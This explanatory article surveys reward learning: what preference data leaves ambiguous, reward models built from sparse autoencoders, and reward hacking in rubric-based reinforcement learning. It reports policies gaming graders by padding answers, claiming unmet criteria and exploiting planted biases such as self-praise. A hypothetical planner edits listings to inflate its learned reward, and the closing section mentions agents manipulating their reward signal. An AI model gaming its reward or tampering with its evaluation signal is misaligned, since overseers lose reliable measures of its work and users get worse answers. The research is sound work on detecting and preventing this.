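The traveller has a weight of −1 on price and 0.5 on comfort. Two new features, "value" (comfort minus price) and "luxury" (comfort plus price), can replace these. A weight of 0.75 on value and −0.25 on luxury gives every trip the same reward as before. The train has a price of 2 and a comfort of 8, so its value is 6, its luxury is 10, and its reward is 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.

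This works for any number of features. Write a trip's features as a vector f and the weights as a vector w, and let A be any invertible matrix. Then

w·f = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Af)

Multiplying the features by the matrix and the weights by its inverse transpose leaves every trip's reward unchanged, so no choice, demonstration or rating can distinguish the two lists. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the extreme case of a list whose only feature is "goodness". This list fits everything but is useless, because anyone who could measure goodness would already know the reward.

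Only a prior can pick one list. The IBP favours short lists of yes-or-no features, and a rubric has to use criteria that people can put into words. Requiring yes-or-no features rules out most mixtures, since the sum of two such features can be 2. But it doesn't rule out all of them. Suppose every long journey in the data is by air:

| Trip | By air (−2), long (−1) | Short flight (−2), long flight (−3) |
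|---|---|---|
| Short train | 0 | 0 |
| Short flight | −2 | −2 |
| Long flight | −3 | −3 |
| Long train (not in the data) | −1 | 0 |

Both lists have two yes-or-no features with ordinary names. The list on the left has smaller weights, while the one on the right gives a long flight one feature instead of two. So a prior that favours small weights can disagree with one that favours few features per trip. This disagreement matters once the traveller is offered a long train.

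People have strong priors of this kind. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most of us would guess that the student wanted small classes and a liberal arts focus, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. The choice fits both explanations, and the standard Bradley-Terry model treats them as equally plausible.

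### Two features that always occur together

Suppose a booking site puts a green label on every low-emission trip and on no others. A traveller gives low emissions a weight of 2 and the label a weight of 0. Every trip in the data has both features or neither, so the choices reveal only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all predict the same choices. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that pairwise comparisons can identify only the directions of the weights that affect differences in reward.

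Suppose the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Once the choices have shown that the weights sum to 2, the estimate for each weight is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. A million more choices of the same kind would not reduce that uncertainty. Any other prior that treats the two features alike also gives an average of 1 each. For example, if only one of the features can matter, emissions and the label are equally likely to have the full weight of 2, so each weight still averages 1.

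The even split does no harm while emissions and labels go together. But an AI planner that can edit flight listings, though not train listings, can separate them:

| Trip | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low-emission train with label | 2 | 2 |
| Low-emission train without label | 1 | 2 |
| Flight with label added by the planner | 1 | 0 |
| Flight without label | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the only train is a new one that the site hasn't labelled yet, and it costs €50 more than the flight. The train's learned reward falls to 0.5, so the planner adds a label to the flight and books it, although the true rewards are 1.5 for the train and 0 for the flight. The reward for joint speed in the distractor experiments came from a similar but weaker coincidence.

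### What remains open about the reward itself

Even without asking about features, we can't always recover the reward. Shifting every trip's reward or changing the scale makes no difference to the best behaviour, as before. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified another such change, called potential-based shaping. It gives every state a number Φ, its potential, and adds this to the reward for each step:

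γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 1, suppose a traveller goes from London to Rome through Paris and gets a reward of −1 for the first leg and −2 for the second. If Paris has a potential of 5 and the other cities 0, the rewards become 4 and −7. The total is still −3, because the 5 added on arriving in Paris is subtracted on leaving. The same cancellation happens on every route, so the best route doesn't change. But someone looking at the reward for each leg would think that the traveller likes arriving in Paris and dislikes leaving. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can change the best behaviour in some environment.

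Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited evidence of each kind, assuming the learner has the right model of the person. The table gives some of their results. "Noisy" means that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value.

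| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible events |
| Noisy choices between complete runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and rewards for unreachable events |
| Perfect choices between complete runs | At least all of the above, plus scale |
| Noisy demonstrations | All shaping, rewards for unreachable events, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
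| Perfect demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones. If someone picks the better of two trips 73% of the time, we can work out how much better it is, whereas if they always picked it, we would learn only which trip is better. This advantage depends on people's mistakes exactly following the formula we assume for how error rates vary with the difference in value.

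Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the environment stays the same, because every reward that fits the evidence usually leads to the same best behaviour. It can do a lot of damage when the environment changes. Suppose half of all trains run late, and the traveller's reward is 2 for an on-time train and −2 for a late one. The average is 0. A reward of −2 for on-time trains and 2 for late ones also averages 0, so it predicts the same demonstrations. If the railway improves until 90% of trains are on time, the average under the true reward rises to 1.6, while the average under the other falls to −1.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that after enough such changes, a reward learned from demonstrations can be almost arbitrary in the new environment. Asking the traveller to compare an on-time train with a late one would show which of the two rewards is correct.

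These results assume the right model of the person, and Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows what can go wrong without it. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

η + β × (difference in reward)

where β is how much attention the person pays to the difference and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the first option. An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw which most people miss.

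Suppose trips A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but A's advantages are hard to notice. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right in every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these choices ranks B above A. More features wouldn't help, because a weighted sum still gives each trip a single score. The choices between A and B imply that A scores 0.4 points above B, and the choices between B and C imply that B scores 2 points above C. A would then have to score 2.4 points above C, but the choices between A and C imply a gap of only 0.4.

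A modeller who sees an inconsistency like that at least knows that something is wrong, and Xing found more of it in votes on Chatbot Arena, a chatbot comparison site, than chance would explain. But consistent choices don't guarantee that the inferred reward is the true one. Xing proves that for *any* reward, some pattern of defaults reproduces the observed choices, so neither more choices nor a prior over rewards can recover the true reward unless we also restrict the possible patterns of attention and defaults.

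### What people believe they are judging

Lang and Forré also start from flaws that evaluators miss. In one of their examples, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. Taken at face value, this feedback rewards hovering. If we knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, we could credit their feedback to grasping instead.

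Lang and Forré formalise this with a "human belief model". It includes an ontology, a function that gives the actual strength of each of the person's features in any outcome, and the strengths the person *believes* are present after seeing an observation, which may be wrong. The person's rating is a weighted sum of the believed strengths, and the outcome's true value is the sum of the actual strengths with the same weights. So if we know the ontology and the beliefs, we can solve for the weights and then score any outcome.

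In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Alice's ratings of stories 2 and 4 are consistent only with a weight of 2 on non-linear plots and −1 on moral lessons. Her rating of story 1 then implies a weight of −2 on rule-breaking, and her rating of story 3 implies a weight of 1 on scariness, so these four ratings are enough to score every possible story.

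Without story 3, any weight on scariness would fit. Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as all the differences in value that such undetected changes in the weights can produce:

ambiguity = Λ(ker E ∩ V)

V is the set of weights we consider possible, ker E is the set of weight changes that don't affect any rating, and Λ turns weights into values of outcomes. A belief model is complete if the ambiguity is zero. Prior knowledge can make up for missing ratings. For example, if we knew that a child's weights on scariness and moral lessons are always opposites, we could infer Alice's weight on scariness without story 3.

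Completeness depends on the values of outcomes, not on the weights. If a regulator issued the green labels and only low-emission trips could have one, we still couldn't divide the weight of 2 between the two features, but the model would be complete because the division would never affect a score. The model becomes incomplete once a planner can add labels itself. So when two features coincide in the data, whether that is dangerous depends on what the policy can do.

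In another example, an evaluator rates pieces of code and doesn't notice that one has a security vulnerability. The ratings are then consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, even a positive one. If we assumed the evaluator saw everything, we would be more confident but wrong, because we would infer that vulnerabilities don't matter to them. Adding a piece of code in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability lets us determine the weight. They can still miss the other vulnerability, as long as we know they missed it.

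That condition is hard to meet. The theory assumes that the person can give exact numerical ratings and that we know their features and beliefs exactly, which nobody does for a real person.

### A larger inventory needs more varied feedback

Lang and Forré therefore ask when a model with different features can replace the person's own. In their terms, one belief model covers another if it can reproduce every pairing of true values and ratings that the other allows. This is guaranteed if each of the person's features is a weighted sum of the model's features, with the same weights for actual and believed strengths. They call this a linear ontology translation. A model with the features "short flight" and "long flight" covers someone who thinks only in terms of flights, because "flight" is the sum of the two. A model with only "flight" doesn't cover someone who objects only to long flights.

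The best theoretical argument for a large inventory is that the more features a model has, the more likely it is that the person's concepts are weighted sums of them. If the model covers those concepts and is complete, the ratings lead to the right value for every possible outcome, whichever mixture of features it uses, so the model doesn't need to find the person's own features.

But Lang and Forré also prove that a covering model's ambiguity is at least as large as that of the model it covers. Suppose the traveller has rated only short flights. A model whose only feature is "flight" can already score long ones, and its scores will be right if the traveller thinks only in terms of flights. A model that separates short from long flights has no information about long ones until the traveller rates one.

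*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much data this takes. If the reward is a weighted sum of p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen examples are enough in the best case, but real datasets need significantly more. Zhang and colleagues' largest dictionary has 65,536 features, and they trained the reward on about 80,000 pairs of answers, or about 1.2 pairs per feature. Those pairs are ordinary chatbot answers that weren't chosen to separate the features, so many of the weights probably depend on coincidences like the green label.

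Making other parts of the model more flexible creates a similar problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the amount of noise vary between answers, so multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Also knowing how likely each answer is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds removes this ambiguity. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) allows the noise in different options to be correlated, and proves that infinitely many such models give the same pairwise choice probabilities.

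Constraints on the weights can offset the ambiguity that a larger inventory introduces. Lang and Forré describe a robot hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator ignores rotations and reflections of the scene, so a model needs only 11 features, one for each distinct combination of layout and action. A model that treats every layout separately has 80. The evaluator sees the grid from below and can't tell a layout from its upside-down mirror image. The larger model could therefore reward pressing in one layout and penalise it in the mirror image, and no feedback would reveal the mistake. Requiring mirror images to have the same reward removes the ambiguity completely, even with 80 features.

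For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal activations as the covering inventory and learning a weight for each one. They find it encouraging that sparse autoencoders turn activations into readable features with a nearly linear step. The hardest part is to represent what the evaluator fails to notice. Their ideas include prompting the language model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this part speculative and have not tested it.

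### Reading features off reward models

Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look directly for the features behind preferences. In the reward model of Zhang and colleagues, a feature described as "ethical considerations" has a weight of +0.00071, and one described as "harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.00088. When they multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose and other scores hardly changed.

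The test intervenes on the reward model, but only in a limited way. The reward is a weighted sum, so changing a feature's weight necessarily changes the scores of answers that activate that feature and no others. The test therefore shows that the feature is active mainly on good answers to safety questions, but not that people preferred those answers because of what the feature responds to.

The autoencoder features help with prediction. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the model scored 73.6, compared with 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer of the same size replaced the pretrained autoencoder. But a good score can't show that the individual features are real, since a different mixture of them could give the same rewards.

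Other methods choose features by how they differ between preferred and rejected answers. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts how often each feature is active in the two groups and keeps the 128 most associated with each group. A small network then learns a score from these 256 features. The method trains fewer than 1% as many parameters as standard reward models and predicts preferences about as well or better. However, these counts don't distinguish a feature that people care about from one that merely accompanies it. If truthful answers in the data also tended to be more formal, the method could select a feature for formal wording as well as one for truthfulness.

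Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, rank 16,384 features by the same kind of contrast, then have GPT-4o rate the top ones for relevance to safety and keep only those with the highest rating. On 500 random features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time. This step removes features that differ between the groups but have nothing to do with safety. Because it relies on GPT-4o's ratings, it acts as a prior about which features should matter and adds no evidence about why people chose as they did.

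In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show how easily a plausible feature can mislead. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations for 1,000 pieces of AI reasoning that had earned a high reward and 1,000 that had earned a low one. They kept the features that best distinguished the two groups and measured how well these features separated them, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation). The score was 0.79, which might suggest that they had found features of good reasoning.

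Without that selection, all 16,384 features together scored only 0.005. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no feature that distinguished the groups well enough to keep. The high-reward texts were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453 for the others, and 99% of them put a final answer in a box, against 69%. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer scored 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

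Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly tracked whether the solution was complete. Their evidence clearly undermines the idea that the features represent good reasoning, but it is weaker evidence of what the features track instead. The score of 0.70 has a margin of 0.20 either way. A classifier that used all the words scored 0.84, and it still scored 0.83 without the words linked to final answers. Differences in subject matter or vocabulary may explain much of the separation.

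The features may also depend on the particular autoencoder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Anyone who derives a list of values from one autoencoder should at least check whether a second one gives a similar list.

### Evidence that would separate the features

The surest way to separate two features is to vary one of them alone. To find out whether the traveller cares about the green label, we could offer two identical trips and put the label on only one. A traveller who doesn't care will choose the labelled trip half the time, while one with a weight of 1 on the label will choose it 73% of the time. Fifty such choices would usually be enough to tell these two travellers apart, whereas a million of the original choices could not. The same approach would help with autoencoder features.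 For example, one could cut the final answer from a well-reasoned solution and see which features change. Nagilla and colleagues left interventions to future work.

Choices from a different setting, such as a second booking site without green labels, can also separate emissions from labels. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of evidence reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out rewards that the other allows. They recommend collecting data from several environments because most sources leave similar ambiguities when they come from the same one.

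People can also say why they chose. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into ten named dimensions for each subject, such as "emotional depth" for films. After each choice, participants saw what the model had inferred and could confirm, remove or change it. Rewards restricted to the named dimensions predicted new choices significantly better than rewards restricted to random directions in two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. Participants' corrections improved the predictions further.

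The named dimensions covered only about 14% to 17% of the variation between options in the films and moral dilemmas, so a real concern could easily fall outside them. People may also give reasons that sound sensible but had little to do with their choice. The experiments show that explanations are useful for prediction. Explanations also support a named feature more than choices alone would, but an intervention would be a stronger test of whether the feature is real.

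Active learning, in which the system chooses its own questions, reduces the number of answers it needs. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, use experimental design theory to decide which lists of options to ask people about. *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like* (2020) chooses its questions carefully and also asks people to explain their answers by saying which features they liked or disliked. In the label example, the posterior is narrow for the sum of the two weights and wide for their difference, so a good active learner would ask about trips that differ only in the label.

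Choices can distinguish two features only if both are already in the inventory, someone can offer options that separate them, and people notice the difference. According to Xing, when attention is low, halving it quadruples the number of answers needed, and better questions can't make up for attention that stays low. For example, a question about two pieces of code that differ only in a subtle vulnerability is ideal for revealing how much the evaluator cares about security, but it reveals nothing if the evaluator can't see the vulnerability.

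## Whether new criteria reduce or increase reward hacking

If an evaluator can't see a security flaw, training a policy on their verdicts makes the problem worse, because training favours whatever gets past them. Adding a criterion about security helps only if the grader can apply it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a rubric can fail under this pressure in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The grader can credit an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, or the rubric can omit something that matters.

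### Errors by the grader

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. Other runs used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields. The panel was not used in training.

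With the weak grader, the whole panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. Measured every 25 steps, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak grader's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the grader gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted something merely related.

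The study also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. It measured how much less likely the policy would be to write its answers if the rubric were removed from its prompt. This gap shrinks while training is working. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that grading errors affect longer rubrics less because independent errors average out, as in the bound of Shen and colleagues. But a policy that learns to hint at things without saying them scores higher on every criterion where the grader accepts hints. Those errors all raise the score, so adding criteria doesn't average them out.

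### A better grader and worse answers

Even with the strong grader, higher rubric scores did not mean better answers. When the panel judged medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
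|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was on *presence* criteria, which require an answer to contain something, such as at least three symptoms. Only 8.6% was on *absence* criteria, which require it to avoid errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

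Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this part of the evidence is correlational. They did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance, and they ran each configuration only once.

The judges without the rubric had instructions to rate conciseness and count false claims, so a long answer could score lower on correctness even if the same share of its claims were true. As answers met more presence criteria, they contained more false claims, but the error rate hardly changed. The trained model may therefore have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

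The effect was much weaker on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The overall rating fell by 0.24, and judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench puts more weight on absence criteria (22.5%), but that can't explain the smaller fall in ratings, because the policy had trained on the other rubrics and these judges saw neither set of rubrics.

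### Why both sides can cite the study

Supporters of adding criteria can point out that the rubrics were incomplete. The rubrics gave little weight to conciseness, and conciseness fell, much as the theorem about omitted attributes would predict. On this view, the remedy would be to add the missing criteria. Several of the researchers, who had earlier developed OnlineRubrics, suggest updating rubrics during training as a next step.

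Supporters of a short list can reply that the easiest criteria to add are those that reward saying more. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could mislead or ramble. OnlineRubrics can also easily spot a fact that only one of two answers mentions.

Adding absence criteria may not be enough. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that leaving out "pitfall" criteria, which language models had written to penalise likely mistakes, made little difference. The criteria may not have been specific enough to catch the mistakes the policy made. In the same experiments, a broad range of criteria worked better than essential ones alone.

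Rubrics do not always make answers longer, either. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a policy on instruction-following prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. The policy's answers became 33% shorter, while the number with perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81.

### Compensation and dilution

Adding criteria to a rubric can dilute the existing ones, because each then makes up a smaller share of the total score. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a winter hike, and the rubric has four criteria with a weight of 5 each. One is a safety criterion that requires the answer to warn about avalanches. An answer that meets only the other three scores 15/20, so leaving out the warning lowers the score by 0.25. Now add eight more criteria of weight 5, such as naming a café and listing what to pack. Leaving out the warning then lowers the score by only 5/60, or about 0.08.

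The new criteria also make it easier to offset lost safety points with points for cafés. An answer that meets every criterion except the avalanche warning scores 0.92. A short answer that meets all four original criteria and none of the new ones scores 0.33.

However, the drop from 0.25 to 0.08 overstates dilution under GRPO, where saturated criteria don't dilute the warning at all. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that dividing by the total weight makes no difference under GRPO, because the divisor cancels when scores are standardised within a group.

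If each criterion is instead met by half the answers, independently of the others, then with four criteria, answers that include the warning score on average 1 standard deviation higher than answers without it. With twelve criteria, the difference falls to 0.58 standard deviations, so the warning loses 42% of its influence rather than two-thirds.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether awarding separate points is itself the problem. After training on medical rubrics, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 on HealthBench's own rubrics, up from 26.6. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which check whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of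 which was not to bury the referral in a long answer.

Before training, the reward already favored naming more items over giving important advice. Naming an extra item in an answer without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. In a medical rubric, these might cover ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what to do next. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all the group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points.

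Awarding a group's points only when all its criteria are met makes isolated facts less valuable. If a policy is certain to meet one of three criteria and has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the other two, it earns the group's points 25% of the time. If those chances are 90% each, it earns them 81% of the time.

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | HealthBench rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
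| Separate points | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Separate points, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Separate points, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. Giving one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, so requiring every criterion to hold isn't essential. In both methods, no criterion earns points on its own.

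The failure clauses are in effect new absence criteria. ProRubric scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria with them and 34.5 without them, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

No method that kept training on these rewards came close to the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, and its answers were 9,800 characters long, up from 3,000 before training. The harm also depended on the subject. With separate points, the equivalent score fell by 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing.

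*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) replaces the sum of rubric points with a method from exam statistics that treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality. A policy trained this way scored 1.7 points higher on the criteria overall than one trained on summed points, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on hard medical and science criteria. These scores come from rubrics, so they don't show whether reward hacking fell.

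### When a criterion rewards the wrong thing

New criteria can also be false. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created a similar situation, called CHERRL, by planting biases in the grader. The reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had one of these features: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They recorded the rubric score separately, so they could see when the policy began to pursue the bonus at the expense of that score.

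They tested each bias on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations:

| Bias | Task | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
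| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, and a ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. When the feature was less common in good answers, hacking began later. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it often accompanies.

If the pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for methods that derive criteria by comparing better and worse answers. A false criterion from such a method would tend to describe something that accompanies good answers, so the policy might exploit it early.

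Reward hacking could leave the policy worse than before training. On the medical test, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. But an AI monitor that read the training logs, without access to the separate rubric scores, detected hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Such monitoring could give developers time to revise the rubric.

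### Changing which criteria count

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes rubric hacking as overfitting to a point estimate, where the policy trains on one rubric as if it were certainly right. A Bayesian alternative would average over many plausible rubrics.

Rubric Dropout has a similar effect without adding any new criteria. At each training step, it randomly drops some of the criteria from the reward, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. All the answers to a question are scored on the same subset, so their scores remain comparable.

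Suppose two answers each lead their group by 12 points. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, and the other gets 1 point from each of twelve. If dropout removes each criterion with a 50% chance, both lead by 6 points on average, but the standard deviation is 6 for the first answer and only 1.7 for the second. Dropout makes the reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion much less reliable than the reward for an answer that does better on many. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

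The trained models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini graded their answers during training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked their answers to separate benchmark questions. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model.

| Subject | Dropout | Peak score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
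| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. The science score still fell by 16.4 points with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Almost every configuration had only one run.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the protection from dropout. If each of two such criteria is dropped independently with 50% probability, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Dropping them together removes both half the time, and this raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Redundant criteria may therefore be more harmful in training than they appear when a judge only predicts preferences.

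### Repairing rubrics before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for loopholes in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. In their method, RubricArmor, one language model writes an answer meant to get full marks despite a serious defect. If the grader awards full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision must lower the bad answer's score and pass a review of whether the other valid criteria have survived. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

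For example, a rubric might check only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks, so the repair is to add a check for that error.

Across nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers.

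Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. In one of the two exceptions, another policy had a higher AlpacaEval win rate (40.0% against 39.6%) but a lower one after adjusting for length (31.9% against 33.6%). These results are indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since the experiment didn't track whether a stronger judge's scores fell as the training reward rose.

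*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) measures how often adversarial answers can exploit generated rubrics on tasks that are impossible to complete as asked, where the honest answer is to say so. On 45 selected tasks, these answers exploited even the best generator's rubrics 36% of the time, but never exploited rubrics that followed the evidence faithfully. The rates are uncertain, because one generator's rate varied from 33% to 76% depending only on how the benchmark verified the answers.

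Repeated rewriting can also make hacking worse if the policy writes its own rubrics. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with a 30-billion-parameter model. The model's score on search tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round. The share of rewards at or near the minimum or maximum had risen from 5% to 20% one round earlier, which was a warning sign.

### More criteria or better ones

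None of these experiments varies the number of criteria while holding their quality fixed. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* does train four policies on rubrics of different sizes:

| Criteria per rubric | Search tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| 15–25 | 45.4 | 68.9 |
| 25–30 | 49.4 | 69.9 |
| 40–50 | 50.6 | 69.0 |

The largest rubrics worked best for search, and the smallest worked best for reasoning. The paper describes the search results as rising steadily with rubric size, but the second-smallest rubrics did worst. A language model wrote new rubrics for each size, so their content may have changed along with their length. The comparison also doesn't measure hacking.

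In RubricArmor, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 62.1% to 73.6% while the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66. Better criteria helped, but the result is weak evidence about the effect of adding more.

Yang, Guo and colleagues varied how many criteria from the same rubrics counted at each step. In medicine, leaving out 20% to 50% of the criteria gave scores above the baseline of 28.2, while leaving out 60% gave 27.7. But the omitted criteria returned at later steps, so this isn't the same as training on a permanently shorter list.

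The evidence therefore doesn't show that adding criteria generally reduces or increases reward hacking. Hacking can vary greatly even when the criteria stay the same, depending on the grader and on how the reward combines the grader's verdicts.

A direct test could start with 40 expert-checked criteria per question and train separate policies on a random 10, a random 20 or all 40. Random selection would keep the average quality and the balance of presence and absence criteria about the same. Judges who can't see the rubric would compare the policies' answers throughout training. Repeating the test with one overall score would show whether a long list is harmful in itself or only when a policy can earn points for each criterion separately.

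## Whether old values keep their meaning when new concepts arrive

A reward model can keep every old feature and weight and still score new outcomes wrongly. Suppose a model has learned that a traveller who objects to emissions gives any flight a weight of −2. Airlines then introduce electric planes, and the model gains a feature for them. An electric flight is still a flight, so the old weight applies, and the model penalises something the traveller doesn't mind.

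### Goals that lose their definition

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the general problem an ontological crisis. An agent predicts the effects of its actions with a model of the world, and its goal gives a value to every state in that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the goal has no values for the new states. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. It calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all.

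This can happen even when the goal isn't vague. The article *ontology identification* uses the goal "make diamonds", which seems easy to define exactly, and argues that a hand-written version would still have problems.

One solution is to define the goal over what the agent senses, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical universal agent, does this by maximising the values in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

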